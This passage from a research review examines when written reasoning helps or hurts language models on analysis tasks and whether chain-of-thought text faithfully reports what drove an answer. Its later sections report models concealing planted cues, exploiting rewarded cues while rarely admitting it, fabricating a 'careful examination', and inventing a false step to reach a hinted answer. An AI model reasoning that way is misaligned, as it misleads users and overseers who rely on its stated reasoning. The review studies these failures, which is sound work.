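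Only Gemma 4 allows a comparison within one model, since the other two used separately trained versions for each mode. Its small average change combines two opposite effects. When Gemma received a prose summary of a person's earlier answers, thinking lowered accuracy at all five levels of detail, by 1.6 points on average. When it received the questions and answers themselves, thinking raised accuracy at four of the five levels, and the average gain over all five was 1.2 points. The summaries had lost information. One turned the lowest of six points on an agreement scale into a plain statement that the person did not react that way. Ministral 3 showed the opposite pattern, gaining with summaries and not with the original answers, which is evidence against the plausible explanation that reasoning works better on exact answers than on a loose paraphrase.

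Kinzinger and Hartmann gave their models true information about each person, but *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) varied the quality of the information in the prompt. With no extra information, thinking raised accuracy by 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for a Hunyuan model. With misleading information, it added only 2 to 3 points for Qwen, and with two misleading items it lowered Hunyuan's accuracy. So a gain measured on clean data may not carry over to a data set with a wrong label or a false note in its documentation.

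### Choosing and running a hypothesis test

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark built from 425 hypothesis tests in economics, biology and medicine. An agent receives a scientific question, a data set and a description of the data, and must choose the method itself. It writes and runs code in R, a statistical programming language, then reports a p-value and whether the result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect.

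Miao and colleagues score the answers in two ways. The looser score requires only the same conclusion as the reference analysis, which comes from a published paper or teaching material. The strict score also requires a similar p-value. They convert each p-value to $z(p) = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and allow a difference of less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.02, an agent passes the strict score with a p-value between about 0.005 and the 0.05 threshold.

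The benchmark has 203 easy and 222 hard tasks. The hard tasks require methods that must be specified carefully, or contain deliberate flaws in the data. The following table gives the average success rate of a single attempt.

| Model | Easy, conclusion | Easy, strict | Hard, conclusion | Hard, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
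| The same, after imitation | 51.6% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 14.3% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 81.6% | 44.4% | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| The same, after both (Fisher-R1-7B) | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |

The conclusion scores on hard tasks are not impressive, because there are only two possible conclusions and always giving the more common one would score at least 50%. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 58.3% of hard tasks, but it gave both the right conclusion and a suitable p-value on only about half as many.

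The lower rows are the closest P-Bench comes to testing the value of written steps. For the imitation stage, Miao and colleagues trained a small model on 3,851 analyses written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each analysis explored the data in two rounds, checked the assumptions, chose and ran a method, and drew a conclusion. This training made a single attempt less likely to reach the right conclusion, but it raised the share of hard tasks on which at least one of three attempts passed the strict test from 25.2% to 30.2%.

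The large gain in single attempts came from reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward based on how close the p-value was to the reference and 10% on the conclusion. Reinforcement learning also worked better after imitation than without it. Writing out a proper sequence of steps may therefore have given the model a useful starting point, but the analyses became reliable only after feedback on the results.

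Miao and colleagues also examined one run per task to see where each model failed. The untrained 7B model had 185 operational failures (roughly, runs that never produced a usable analysis), while Fisher-R1-7B had 36. Errors in selecting a method fell from 50 to 29, even though many more runs got far enough to make one. Among runs without operational failures, the rate of these errors fell from about 21% to 7%.

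Of the 213 tasks that Fisher-R1-7B still failed, 78 involved a poorly specified model or study design, including the 29 with a wrong method, and 65 involved mishandled flaws in the data. The researchers found no case in which the p-value calculation was the only problem. Once an agent can run statistical code, its remaining mistakes mostly concern what to run and on which data. An agent can also notice a problem and fail to account for it. In one cancer data set, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but then used a linear regression that those values distorted, and it reported an association that did not appear in a rank-based test.

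Some analyses that fail under strict scoring may be defensible. Miao and colleagues left the choice of method out of the reward because they acknowledge that several methods can be reasonable for one question. They also did not run any model both with and without thinking, which is a more serious gap for judging written steps. Their results show that training can improve how agents test hypotheses, but do not separate the effect of the reasoning text from that of better code and more completed runs.

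### Causal questions

*HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' error rates with and without thinking by checking their statements against described worlds whose true state is known. On perceptual questions, which a model can answer by reading the description carefully, thinking reduced the error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. On causal questions, which require working out what would happen next, the error rate rose with thinking, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus.

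A model could do badly at predicting events in a described world and still correctly identify stone size as a confounder in the comparison between two operations. *CausalFlip* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can tell if an association in data is causal. It pairs questions that have opposite causal structures and different correct answers, including some built around a confounder. A model that relies on familiar associations between words will tend to give both questions the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong. The two versions of the kidney-stone table, one split by stone size and the other by bleeding, would make a good pair.

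## Analysis tasks on which written steps lower accuracy

Written steps can also make a model's answers less accurate. This is more likely when the answer depends on a pattern that is hard to put into words, when a simple rule fits most but not all of the data, or when the data contain a plausible but misleading variable. Agents can also lose accuracy by reasoning about something they should have looked up or computed with code. Written steps do not necessarily lower accuracy on easy tasks. The best-known losses come from models released in 2024, and some of the newer evidence is weaker than its headline figures make it appear.

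### Tasks on which deliberation hurts people

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they have to put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) made much larger versions of six of these tasks and tested models on them with and without written steps. The models did consistently worse with steps on three of the six: learning an artificial grammar, recognizing faces, and learning labels that have exceptions.

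An artificial grammar is a set of rules for which letters may follow which. The model saw 15 strings that obeyed the rules, but not the rules themselves, and had to decide whether a new string obeyed them. Half of the new strings broke the rules because the researchers had changed one letter in each, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
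| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Liu and colleagues also gave a tenth of the problems to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o answered 94.0% of the same problems correctly without written steps. This 36-point gap is the study's headline figure, but it comes from comparing two different models, because the researchers could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning.

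In the face task, the model saw a computer-generated face and had to pick the same person out of five pictures. All the faces fitted the same description of features such as age group and hair colour, so the model could not use such a description to tell them apart. Writing out steps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8% to 94.8%. The other four models also scored lower with steps, although one model's difference could easily be chance.

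The task with exceptions is the closest to working with data. The model had to sort ten vehicles into two categories. One feature matched the category 80% of the time, and the licence plate uniquely identified each vehicle. The model saw the correct answer after each guess and repeated the list until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote out steps. When it wrote out steps, it stopped improving at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by using only the 80% feature, even though its prompt already contained all the correct answers.

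Liu and colleagues suggest that language expresses broad, simple rules well but is bad at expressing small visual differences, complicated letter patterns and arbitrary exceptions. A model that writes steps tends to turn the evidence into a verbal rule, and later steps build on it. The vehicle task supports this explanation, because written steps no longer lowered accuracy once a prompt gave models a suitable strategy, which was to match licence plates. On the grammar task, however, hints about how to reason recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

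The vehicle task rewards memorization, which is often not what an analyst wants. Someone who had to classify new vehicles would need the rule that works 80% of the time, because the old licence plates wouldn't help. The result is more relevant to the reading stage of an analysis. Suppose two of the hospitals in the kidney-stone data recorded stone size in a different unit. A model that summarized the coding as a single rule could overlook those hospitals, even with notes about the difference in its prompt.

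### Why some human weaknesses did not carry over

People become worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other if they first try to explain how both could be true. Most models, by contrast, did as well or better when they wrote out steps, and on one set of statements GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9%. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, whereas models have seen a lot of it. Models may still have some of this weakness, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best score without steps on those statements, fell from 73.2% to 68.2% with them.

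People also choose worse apartments if they deliberate after seeing a long list of features for a few seconds each, probably because they cannot remember all the features. A model has the whole list in its prompt and can use written steps to add up the advantages and disadvantages. When one apartment was clearly the best, steps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 43% to 20%, largely because it often failed to return an answer.

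The remaining task is to work out how much water a glass should hold so that, when someone tilts it together with another glass, the water reaches both rims at the same angle. People do better if they imagine the movement than if they reason in words. Models have no experience of movement, and written steps made no clear difference to accuracy for any of the five models. With only 100 problems, even one model's 8-point fall could be chance.

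Choosing tasks this way worked well for finding losses. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results, from all six tasks, with random samples of 50 from the comparisons Sprague and colleagues had run. None of 100,000 samples showed as large an average loss. The researchers were looking for losses, so this does not show that losses are common. All the models date from 2024, and the effect varied widely even among those, so the study is more useful as a guide to which tasks to test than as evidence about current models.

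### Misleading variables

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models can do worse when they reason for longer. In one task, a regression problem with misleading features, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, such as how long they studied and slept. Study time was the best predictor. When they reasoned for longer, some models gave more weight to plausible but less predictive features, such as sleep and stress. Showing the models examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

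A change of this kind matters more to an analyst than an arithmetic mistake because it changes the specification. The model can do the arithmetic correctly and still base its prediction on the wrong variable. Without examples, it also has no data showing which variable matters, so it has to rely on what seems plausible, and a longer chain gives it more room to justify a weak predictor. An agent with the full data set could instead fit the regression to see which variables predict grades, though this would not show which ones cause them.

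### Sentiment labels

Researchers often sort text into categories, for example when coding survey comments. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested language models on this task using film reviews with two labels (positive or negative), product reviews with five, and social media comments with 27 emotions. They ran 504 combinations of model, data set, reasoning setting and number of worked examples, and scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses a label or assigns a wrong one.

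In their headline averages, reasoning lowers F1 by 4.8 points on film reviews and 3.6 points on product reviews, and raises it by 2.0 points on emotions. These averages combine two kinds of comparison. Seven model pairs compare the same model with thinking mode on and off. The other five compare a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was built from, so they differ in training as well as in whether the model writes steps. Averaging the two groups separately gives different results.

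| Data set | All comparisons | Thinking on or off, no examples | Thinking on or off, best number of examples | Reasoning model or its base, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 labels) | −4.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −5.9 |
| Product reviews (5 labels) | −3.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 | −7.6 |
| Emotions (27 labels) | +2.0 | +4.3 | +3.4 | about −2 |

On film reviews, turning thinking on made almost no difference. The largest fall in the last column, 19.9 points, comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and it disappeared once both models were given examples. The overall average for film reviews may also reflect a few very low scores. The F1 scores in that average have a standard deviation of more than 20 points, both with and without reasoning, although nearly all the scores that Huang and Wang list individually are between 92 and 99.

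The evidence of a loss is better for product reviews. Without examples, the effect of thinking ranged from −10.2 points for IBM's small Granite 3.3-2B to +12.2 for Mistral's Magistral-24B. With the best number of examples for each mode, thinking lowered the average by 3 points, mainly because three of the seven models did much worse. Examples seem to provide much of what thinking would otherwise add. With them, for instance, Magistral's 12-point gain became a loss of about 1 point.

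Huang and Wang conclude that reasoning helps more as the number of labels grows, but the comparisons within one model do not fully support this. Thinking failed to help more often on product reviews, which have five labels (8 of 14 comparisons), than on film reviews, which have two (5 of 14). It failed least often on emotions (2 of 14). The three data sets also contain different kinds of text, which could explain part of the difference.

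Huang and Wang also read some of the models' reasoning. On clearly positive reviews, it often focused on small faults, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally led to the wrong label. They do not report how often this happened. The same attention to detail helps when a model has to distinguish disappointment from sadness, because the difference can depend on a minor detail. For a survey with broad categories, giving the model a few good examples and asking for a direct answer would probably be about as accurate as having it reason first, which took up to 54 times as long.

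### Misreadings in written code

Thinking can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. For *IndustryCode*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 579 programming problems based on code from industry, including some in Stata, a language for statistical analysis. They sorted the mistakes that ByteDance's Doubao-1.6 model made with thinking off and on.

| Type of failure | Thinking off | Thinking on |
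|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Misinterpreted problem | 15.0% | 30.4% |
| Text of the problem or reasoning mixed into the code | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| Invented functions or facts | 8.7% | 12.4% |
| Syntax error | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Unfinished code | 1.2% | 1.9% |

It is unclear what the percentages are shares of, so they do not establish that faulty reasoning nearly vanished while misreadings doubled. They add up to 43.0% with thinking off and 84.1% with thinking on, so if they are shares of the failures, some failures are missing. Some are also missing if they are shares of all the problems, because with thinking off the model failed more than half of the problems in every language. A larger percentage could therefore mean more failures of that type, or just that the researchers put more failures into one of these six groups.

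With thinking, Doubao-1.6's average score rose slightly, from 24.4% to 27.7%. This rise is hard to interpret because the average gives the four languages equal weight and the test appears to have included only six Stata problems, so one more correct Stata answer raises the average by about 4 points. The model's score rose 6 points in Python and 4 in C++ but fell 31 in MATLAB. Of the five other models that Zeng and colleagues tested with and without thinking, three had a higher average with thinking and two had a lower one.

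Zeng and colleagues' examples are more informative about how such mistakes happen. In one, the task included background on a measure of plant health that satellites can estimate. With thinking on, Doubao-1.6 copied a line of this background into its program as if it were code, so the program could not run. Another example is less convincing because they blame a misreading on the model storing an image's height as a number that cannot be negative, but the code they print allows negative heights.

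For someone using an agent, stray text in a program is probably less serious than a misread question. The agent gets an error when it runs the program and can try again. A misread question can produce a program that runs without error but computes the wrong thing, such as the success rate of all patients instead of those with large stones.

### Reasoning instead of using a tool

When a model without thinking gets a hard calculation, it can either answer at once or call a tool. Thinking adds a third option, doing the calculation in words. If the written steps produce an answer, the model may not run any code, and copying and arithmetic errors will then accumulate over a long chain.

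*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written reasoning leading to an error in a system built on Qwen3-8B. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes tasks to other copies, which can search the web, run code or read files. In one problem, the orchestrator correctly handed a calculation to the code tool when thinking was off. With thinking on, it did the calculation in its own reasoning instead of calling the tool, and gave a confident wrong answer.

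Thinking also interfered with searches. In one case, the orchestrator started from a strong assumption about part of the question and wrote a query to confirm it. Without thinking, it wrote a neutral query and found the answer. In another case, it reasoned that an online document would be inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. A similar mistake in data analysis would be to infer a column's contents from its name instead of looking at the values.

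These are individual cases, and Żywot and colleagues do not report how common they are. Overall, thinking in the orchestrator helped on four of their five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Orchestrator thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks that need tools) | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 58.6% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 11.0% | 14.0% |
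| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Using fewer tools was often the right decision. With thinking on, the orchestrator made fewer than half as many tool calls. It made none on the mathematics problems, yet its accuracy there nearly tripled. Thinking also prevented some pointless calls. In one task, the orchestrator without thinking tried 15 times to use a nonexistent video tool, while with thinking it detected that the tool was missing and found the answer through a web search.

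A low number of tool calls is therefore a sign of failure only if the skipped calls would have supplied something the model could not reliably produce in words. Removing the code tool did not lower accuracy on competition mathematics, which needs ingenuity more than long calculation. But an agent that writes out the coefficients of a regression on hundreds of patients without running any code has very probably made them up.

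### Easy questions

Researchers often call losses like these "overthinking", but they use the word in two ways. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for redundant reasoning that makes answers worse. Others also use it for reasoning that is merely unnecessary, as when a model writes a thousand extra words about an easy question and still answers it correctly.

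Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025, *OptimalThinkingBench*) provide good evidence that written steps are mostly wasted on easy questions. They had a model write questions in 72 subjects, from physics to history, and kept only those it answered the same way eight more times. One example is the length in centimetres of a 1-metre steel rod. They added some easy mathematics problems and tested 33 models, several with thinking both on and off.

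| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |

In these results, thinking improved the accuracy of all four models on simple questions, although Aggarwal and colleagues write that models overthink such questions without improving performance. Averaged over the Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 94.5% to 97.0%, removing almost half of the errors. The gain is more striking because a question was included only if a model without a thinking mode gave the same answer nine times, which left little room for thinking to help.

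Thinking did lower accuracy on some individual questions. The researchers generated 128 answers per model to find questions on which the two modes reliably differed. On some of these, the thinking model found the right answer early but kept reasoning, introduced conflicting information and ended with a wrong answer. Such cases were evidently rarer than those in which thinking corrected a mistake.

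The amount of reasoning also depended on superficial features of a question. Models wrote more when the answer was a number, even for simple facts, and they wrote about 42 more tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question. A long chain is therefore not good evidence that a question was difficult. Telling the Qwen3 models not to overthink shortened their reasoning on the easy questions by 23% without changing their accuracy.

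Aggarwal and colleagues used a separate program to estimate each question's difficulty and turn on Qwen3's thinking only for the hard ones. Compared with leaving thinking on for every question, this saved a lot of computation but lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 95.9% on the easy questions and from 45.9% to 41.7% on a set of hard reasoning problems.

These results are evidence against treating an easy task as a warning sign, but they provide little information about which tasks are more likely to lose accuracy. The filtering removed ambiguous questions, and the questions did not include a data set in which a weak predictor could look convincing or a few records could break the general rule. Choosing between the pooled and split kidney-stone figures requires only a few divisions, but a model can still be led to the wrong choice, pooling, by the persuasive argument that a larger sample is more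 reliable.

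## Influences on the answer that the written reasoning leaves out

A model that pools the kidney-stone patients may write that a larger sample is more reliable, and that argument may be why it pooled them. But if the prompt also mentioned that the surgeons expected Treatment B to do better, the model may have pooled the patients only because of that remark, and would otherwise have compared patients with stones of similar size. The written reasoning could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers plant an influence themselves, so that they know what the reasoning should mention.

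### How the hint test works

The test usually uses multiple-choice questions. The model first answers a question as it stands. It then gets the same question with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. The researchers keep the cases in which the answer moves to the cued option, since the cue probably caused the change, and count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge it:

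$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the cued option and whose reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all answers that moved to the cued option}}$$

Many researchers call this the faithfulness rate. Since they disagree about whether it measures faithfulness, "acknowledgement rate" is a safer name.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the test on several models, including Qwen-3-32B in thinking mode. With the professor's remark, 84 of Qwen's 500 answers to science questions changed to the option the remark suggested. The written reasoning acknowledged the remark's influence in 29 of these 84 cases, or about 35%. The other 55 cases made up 11% of all the questions.

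However, every chain in that experiment, including those 55, used words from the cue, such as "Stanford" or "professor". The 55 failed the test because it required a chain to state that the cue influenced the answer. If a model writes that the professor favours C and that it will check, then argues for C, its chain mentions the cue but does not state that the cue influenced the answer.

Deciding whether a chain acknowledges an influence is hard, and researchers usually leave it to another model. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge, gpt-oss-20b, with their own reading of 100 chains from smaller models. Their error rates imply that they found 16 acknowledgements and the judge found 14, with only 5 chains in common. The judge's overall rate was about right because its errors cancelled out, but its judgments of individual chains were unreliable. GPT-4o made fewer errors on the same chains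 (13 instead of 20), but it found only 5 acknowledgements in total and would have greatly underestimated the rate.

An answer can also change by chance. A model whose answer varies between B and C may give B the first time and C the second, regardless of the professor's opinion. The test would count this as an unacknowledged influence even though the reasoning left nothing out. Asking the question several times without the cue would show how often the answer changes by chance.

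### Planted cues from 2023 to 2026

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which wrote steps because the prompt asked for them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often picked the option in the favoured position but never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy on a suite of tasks fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers. Turpin and colleagues also found that social biases influenced answers without appearing in the reasoning (Lotz and Wenzel,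 *Research with AI Agents*, 2026).

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Chains that left the cue out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning rewarded a model for exploiting a cue, the model used the cue more often, but its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

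*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and similar cues. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

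Young used two methods to judge the chains. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the cue. The second passed any chain that contained a typical phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Answers that moved | Acknowledged, first method | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
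| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a stolen key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Under the first method, models acknowledge social pressure least often and rule-breaking cues most often. Young suggests that training may encourage models to discuss ethical violations openly. The second method does not support this pattern, because under it models acknowledge the professor's opinion most often. The two results are compatible if the reasoning nearly always mentions the professor but often omits that his opinion decided the answer. Young writes that relative rankings are stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models under the first method and top under the second.

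Reported rates for DeepSeek-R1 vary widely between studies. Chen, Benton and colleagues found 39%, Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Young found 74.8%. Young attributes the difference between 74.8% and 39% to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single published rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing which model to trust with an analysis.

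In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt only asked the model to select an option, so a short answer without reasoning would be normal. Either way, a scientist who reads only the summary at the end of a run can miss an influence that appears in the full trace.

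All these cues pointed, or were meant to point, to wrong answers. In research, a colleague's expectation will often be right. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this holds more widely, models are least likely to report a hint when it improves the answer. A reader could then mistake a correct answer for independent confirmation of what the colleague already believed.

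### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue

People rarely mention in a question that a professor favours option C, so the hint test doesn't show how often models leave influences out of their reasoning on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, such as the release dates of two films, and then asked the same question with the two swapped, so that the correct answer was Yes to one version and No to the other.

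One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, the written reasoning was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but the two are inconsistent.

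Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors went in the direction the model already leaned. For example, if a model tended to answer No across all questions about book length, a pair counted only if the model did worse on the version whose correct answer was Yes.

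| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on (short limit) | 0.04% |

These rates are not comparable to the much higher rates from hint tests, which include only answers that a known influence has already changed. The rates in this table cover all pairs, including those on which the model has no reason to go wrong. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

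The differences at the bottom of the table mean little. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions may still be ambiguous, which is more than enough to account for rates this low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with thinking on was also near-perfect partly because the model often gave no clear answer. With a limit of 1,024 thinking tokens, this happened at least once on 27% of the questions. With a limit of 64,000, it fell to 6.5%, and the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model sometimes made up grounds for an answer in its longer reasoning.

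A contradiction does not prove that the model chose its answer before looking for reasons. The wording of a question could affect which facts the model recalls, and the model could then reason faithfully from a wrong date. For a typical model, only the facts changed in about half of the unfaithful pairs. In about 18%, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, which is harder to explain by faulty recall. The lean towards Yes or No was also partly detectable in a model's internal states before it wrote any reasoning.

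Arcuschin and colleagues also searched for invalid steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off had to find every exponent for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for the exponent 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every exponent above 1, though the trace contained no such examination. When asked about the step in a separate conversation, the same model called it invalid. A data analysis agent would make a similar error if it tried one alternative model and then reported that its result was robust. A reader can check that claim against the code the agent ran.

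Arcuschin and colleagues consider a chain of thought better for finding reasons to reject an answer than for certifying one, because it can omit what influenced the answer. This is sensible for analysis tasks too. An invalid step counts against the conclusion, but even when every step is valid, the model could have reached the conclusion for a reason it left out.

### Does leaving out the cue make reasoning unfaithful?

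Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation of an answer unless someone verifies it by other means. For an explanation to be faithful, they say, each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the reasoning must disclose all the critical causes. Its logic should also be sound, but this requirement is looser because a model may itself reason badly. They do not require an account of every internal computation. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on the chain of thought to explain how the model worked. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

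Barez and colleagues argue partly from architecture: a transformer works on many things in parallel, while a chain of thought describes a single sequence of steps. They cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with memorized patterns, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because the model gave that description after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use it, as Qwen3-8B used its written list when counting records. Barez and colleagues accept that the text can be a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, makes the same exception but argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in a model's internal states.

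Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test itself. They argue that any summary of a complicated process leaves things out, so reasoning that omits the cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They offer three kinds of evidence.

Reasoning that doesn't acknowledge a cue can still affect the answer. In the worked example, 55 cases had no acknowledgement, and replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in 31 of them. But the result varies a great deal. With a different cue and set of questions, the same model kept its answer in all 160 cases.

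Their second argument is that a model often acknowledges the cue if it gets more attempts. They generated 128 chains per question. If $n$ of these give the cued answer and $c$ of the $n$ acknowledge the cue, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen chains acknowledges it is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's remark, the share of cases in which at least one of $k$ chains acknowledged it reached nearly 90% for the small model Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. However, this share rises with $k$ even if acknowledgement is rare and random. If each chain has a 13% chance of acknowledging the remark, at least one of 16 chains will do so about 89% of the time, but a scientist who reads a single chain will see no acknowledgement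 87% of the time.

Errors by the judge add up in the same way. In the hand-checked sample, it wrongly reported an acknowledgement in 9 of the 84 chains without one. At that rate, if errors were independent, a set of 16 chains with no acknowledgements would have an 84% chance of at least one false report. The errors can't have been that common for every cue, since the curves for two other cues hardly rose in the smaller models. But they could account for part of the rise with the professor's remark.

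The third argument is the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava mixed prompts and reasoning from the two runs to find out which of them carried the cue's influence. Let $x$ be the prompt without the cue and $c$ the reasoning written for it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the cue, and let $p$ be the probability of the cued answer. Then, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

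The direct effect is the change in the answer when the cue is added to the prompt but the model keeps the reasoning it wrote without the cue. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays the same but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the cue. When the cue was the professor's remark, all three small models showed a clear indirect effect on every set of questions, so the reasoning influenced the answer even though it contained no words from the cue. One exception was Qwen-3-32B with the cue in hidden data, where inserting the reasoning written with the cue made the cued answer less likely.

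An indirect effect shows that the written reasoning influenced the answer, but the text may still leave out what shaped that reasoning. In some of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model stretched the meaning of a word or skipped better options until it reached the cued answer. Barez and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote an incorrect value of 0.8 for a cosine and went on to get 4. An analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from 4. The false step may well have helped produce the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the model had relied on the hint.

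The two positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a 35% acknowledgement rate does not mean the other 65% of chains are fabricated. Nor does a high rate guarantee that the rest of the reasoning is faithful, as Barez and colleagues point out. But a cue that changes the answer is a critical cause of it, and calling a chain that omits the cue "incomplete" does not help a reader who needs to know about it. Barez and colleagues answer the objection only briefly, saying that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is a dangerous risk. That is a reason to verify the reasoning, but it gives little indication of how often the reasoning misleads.

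### When an analyst states an expectation

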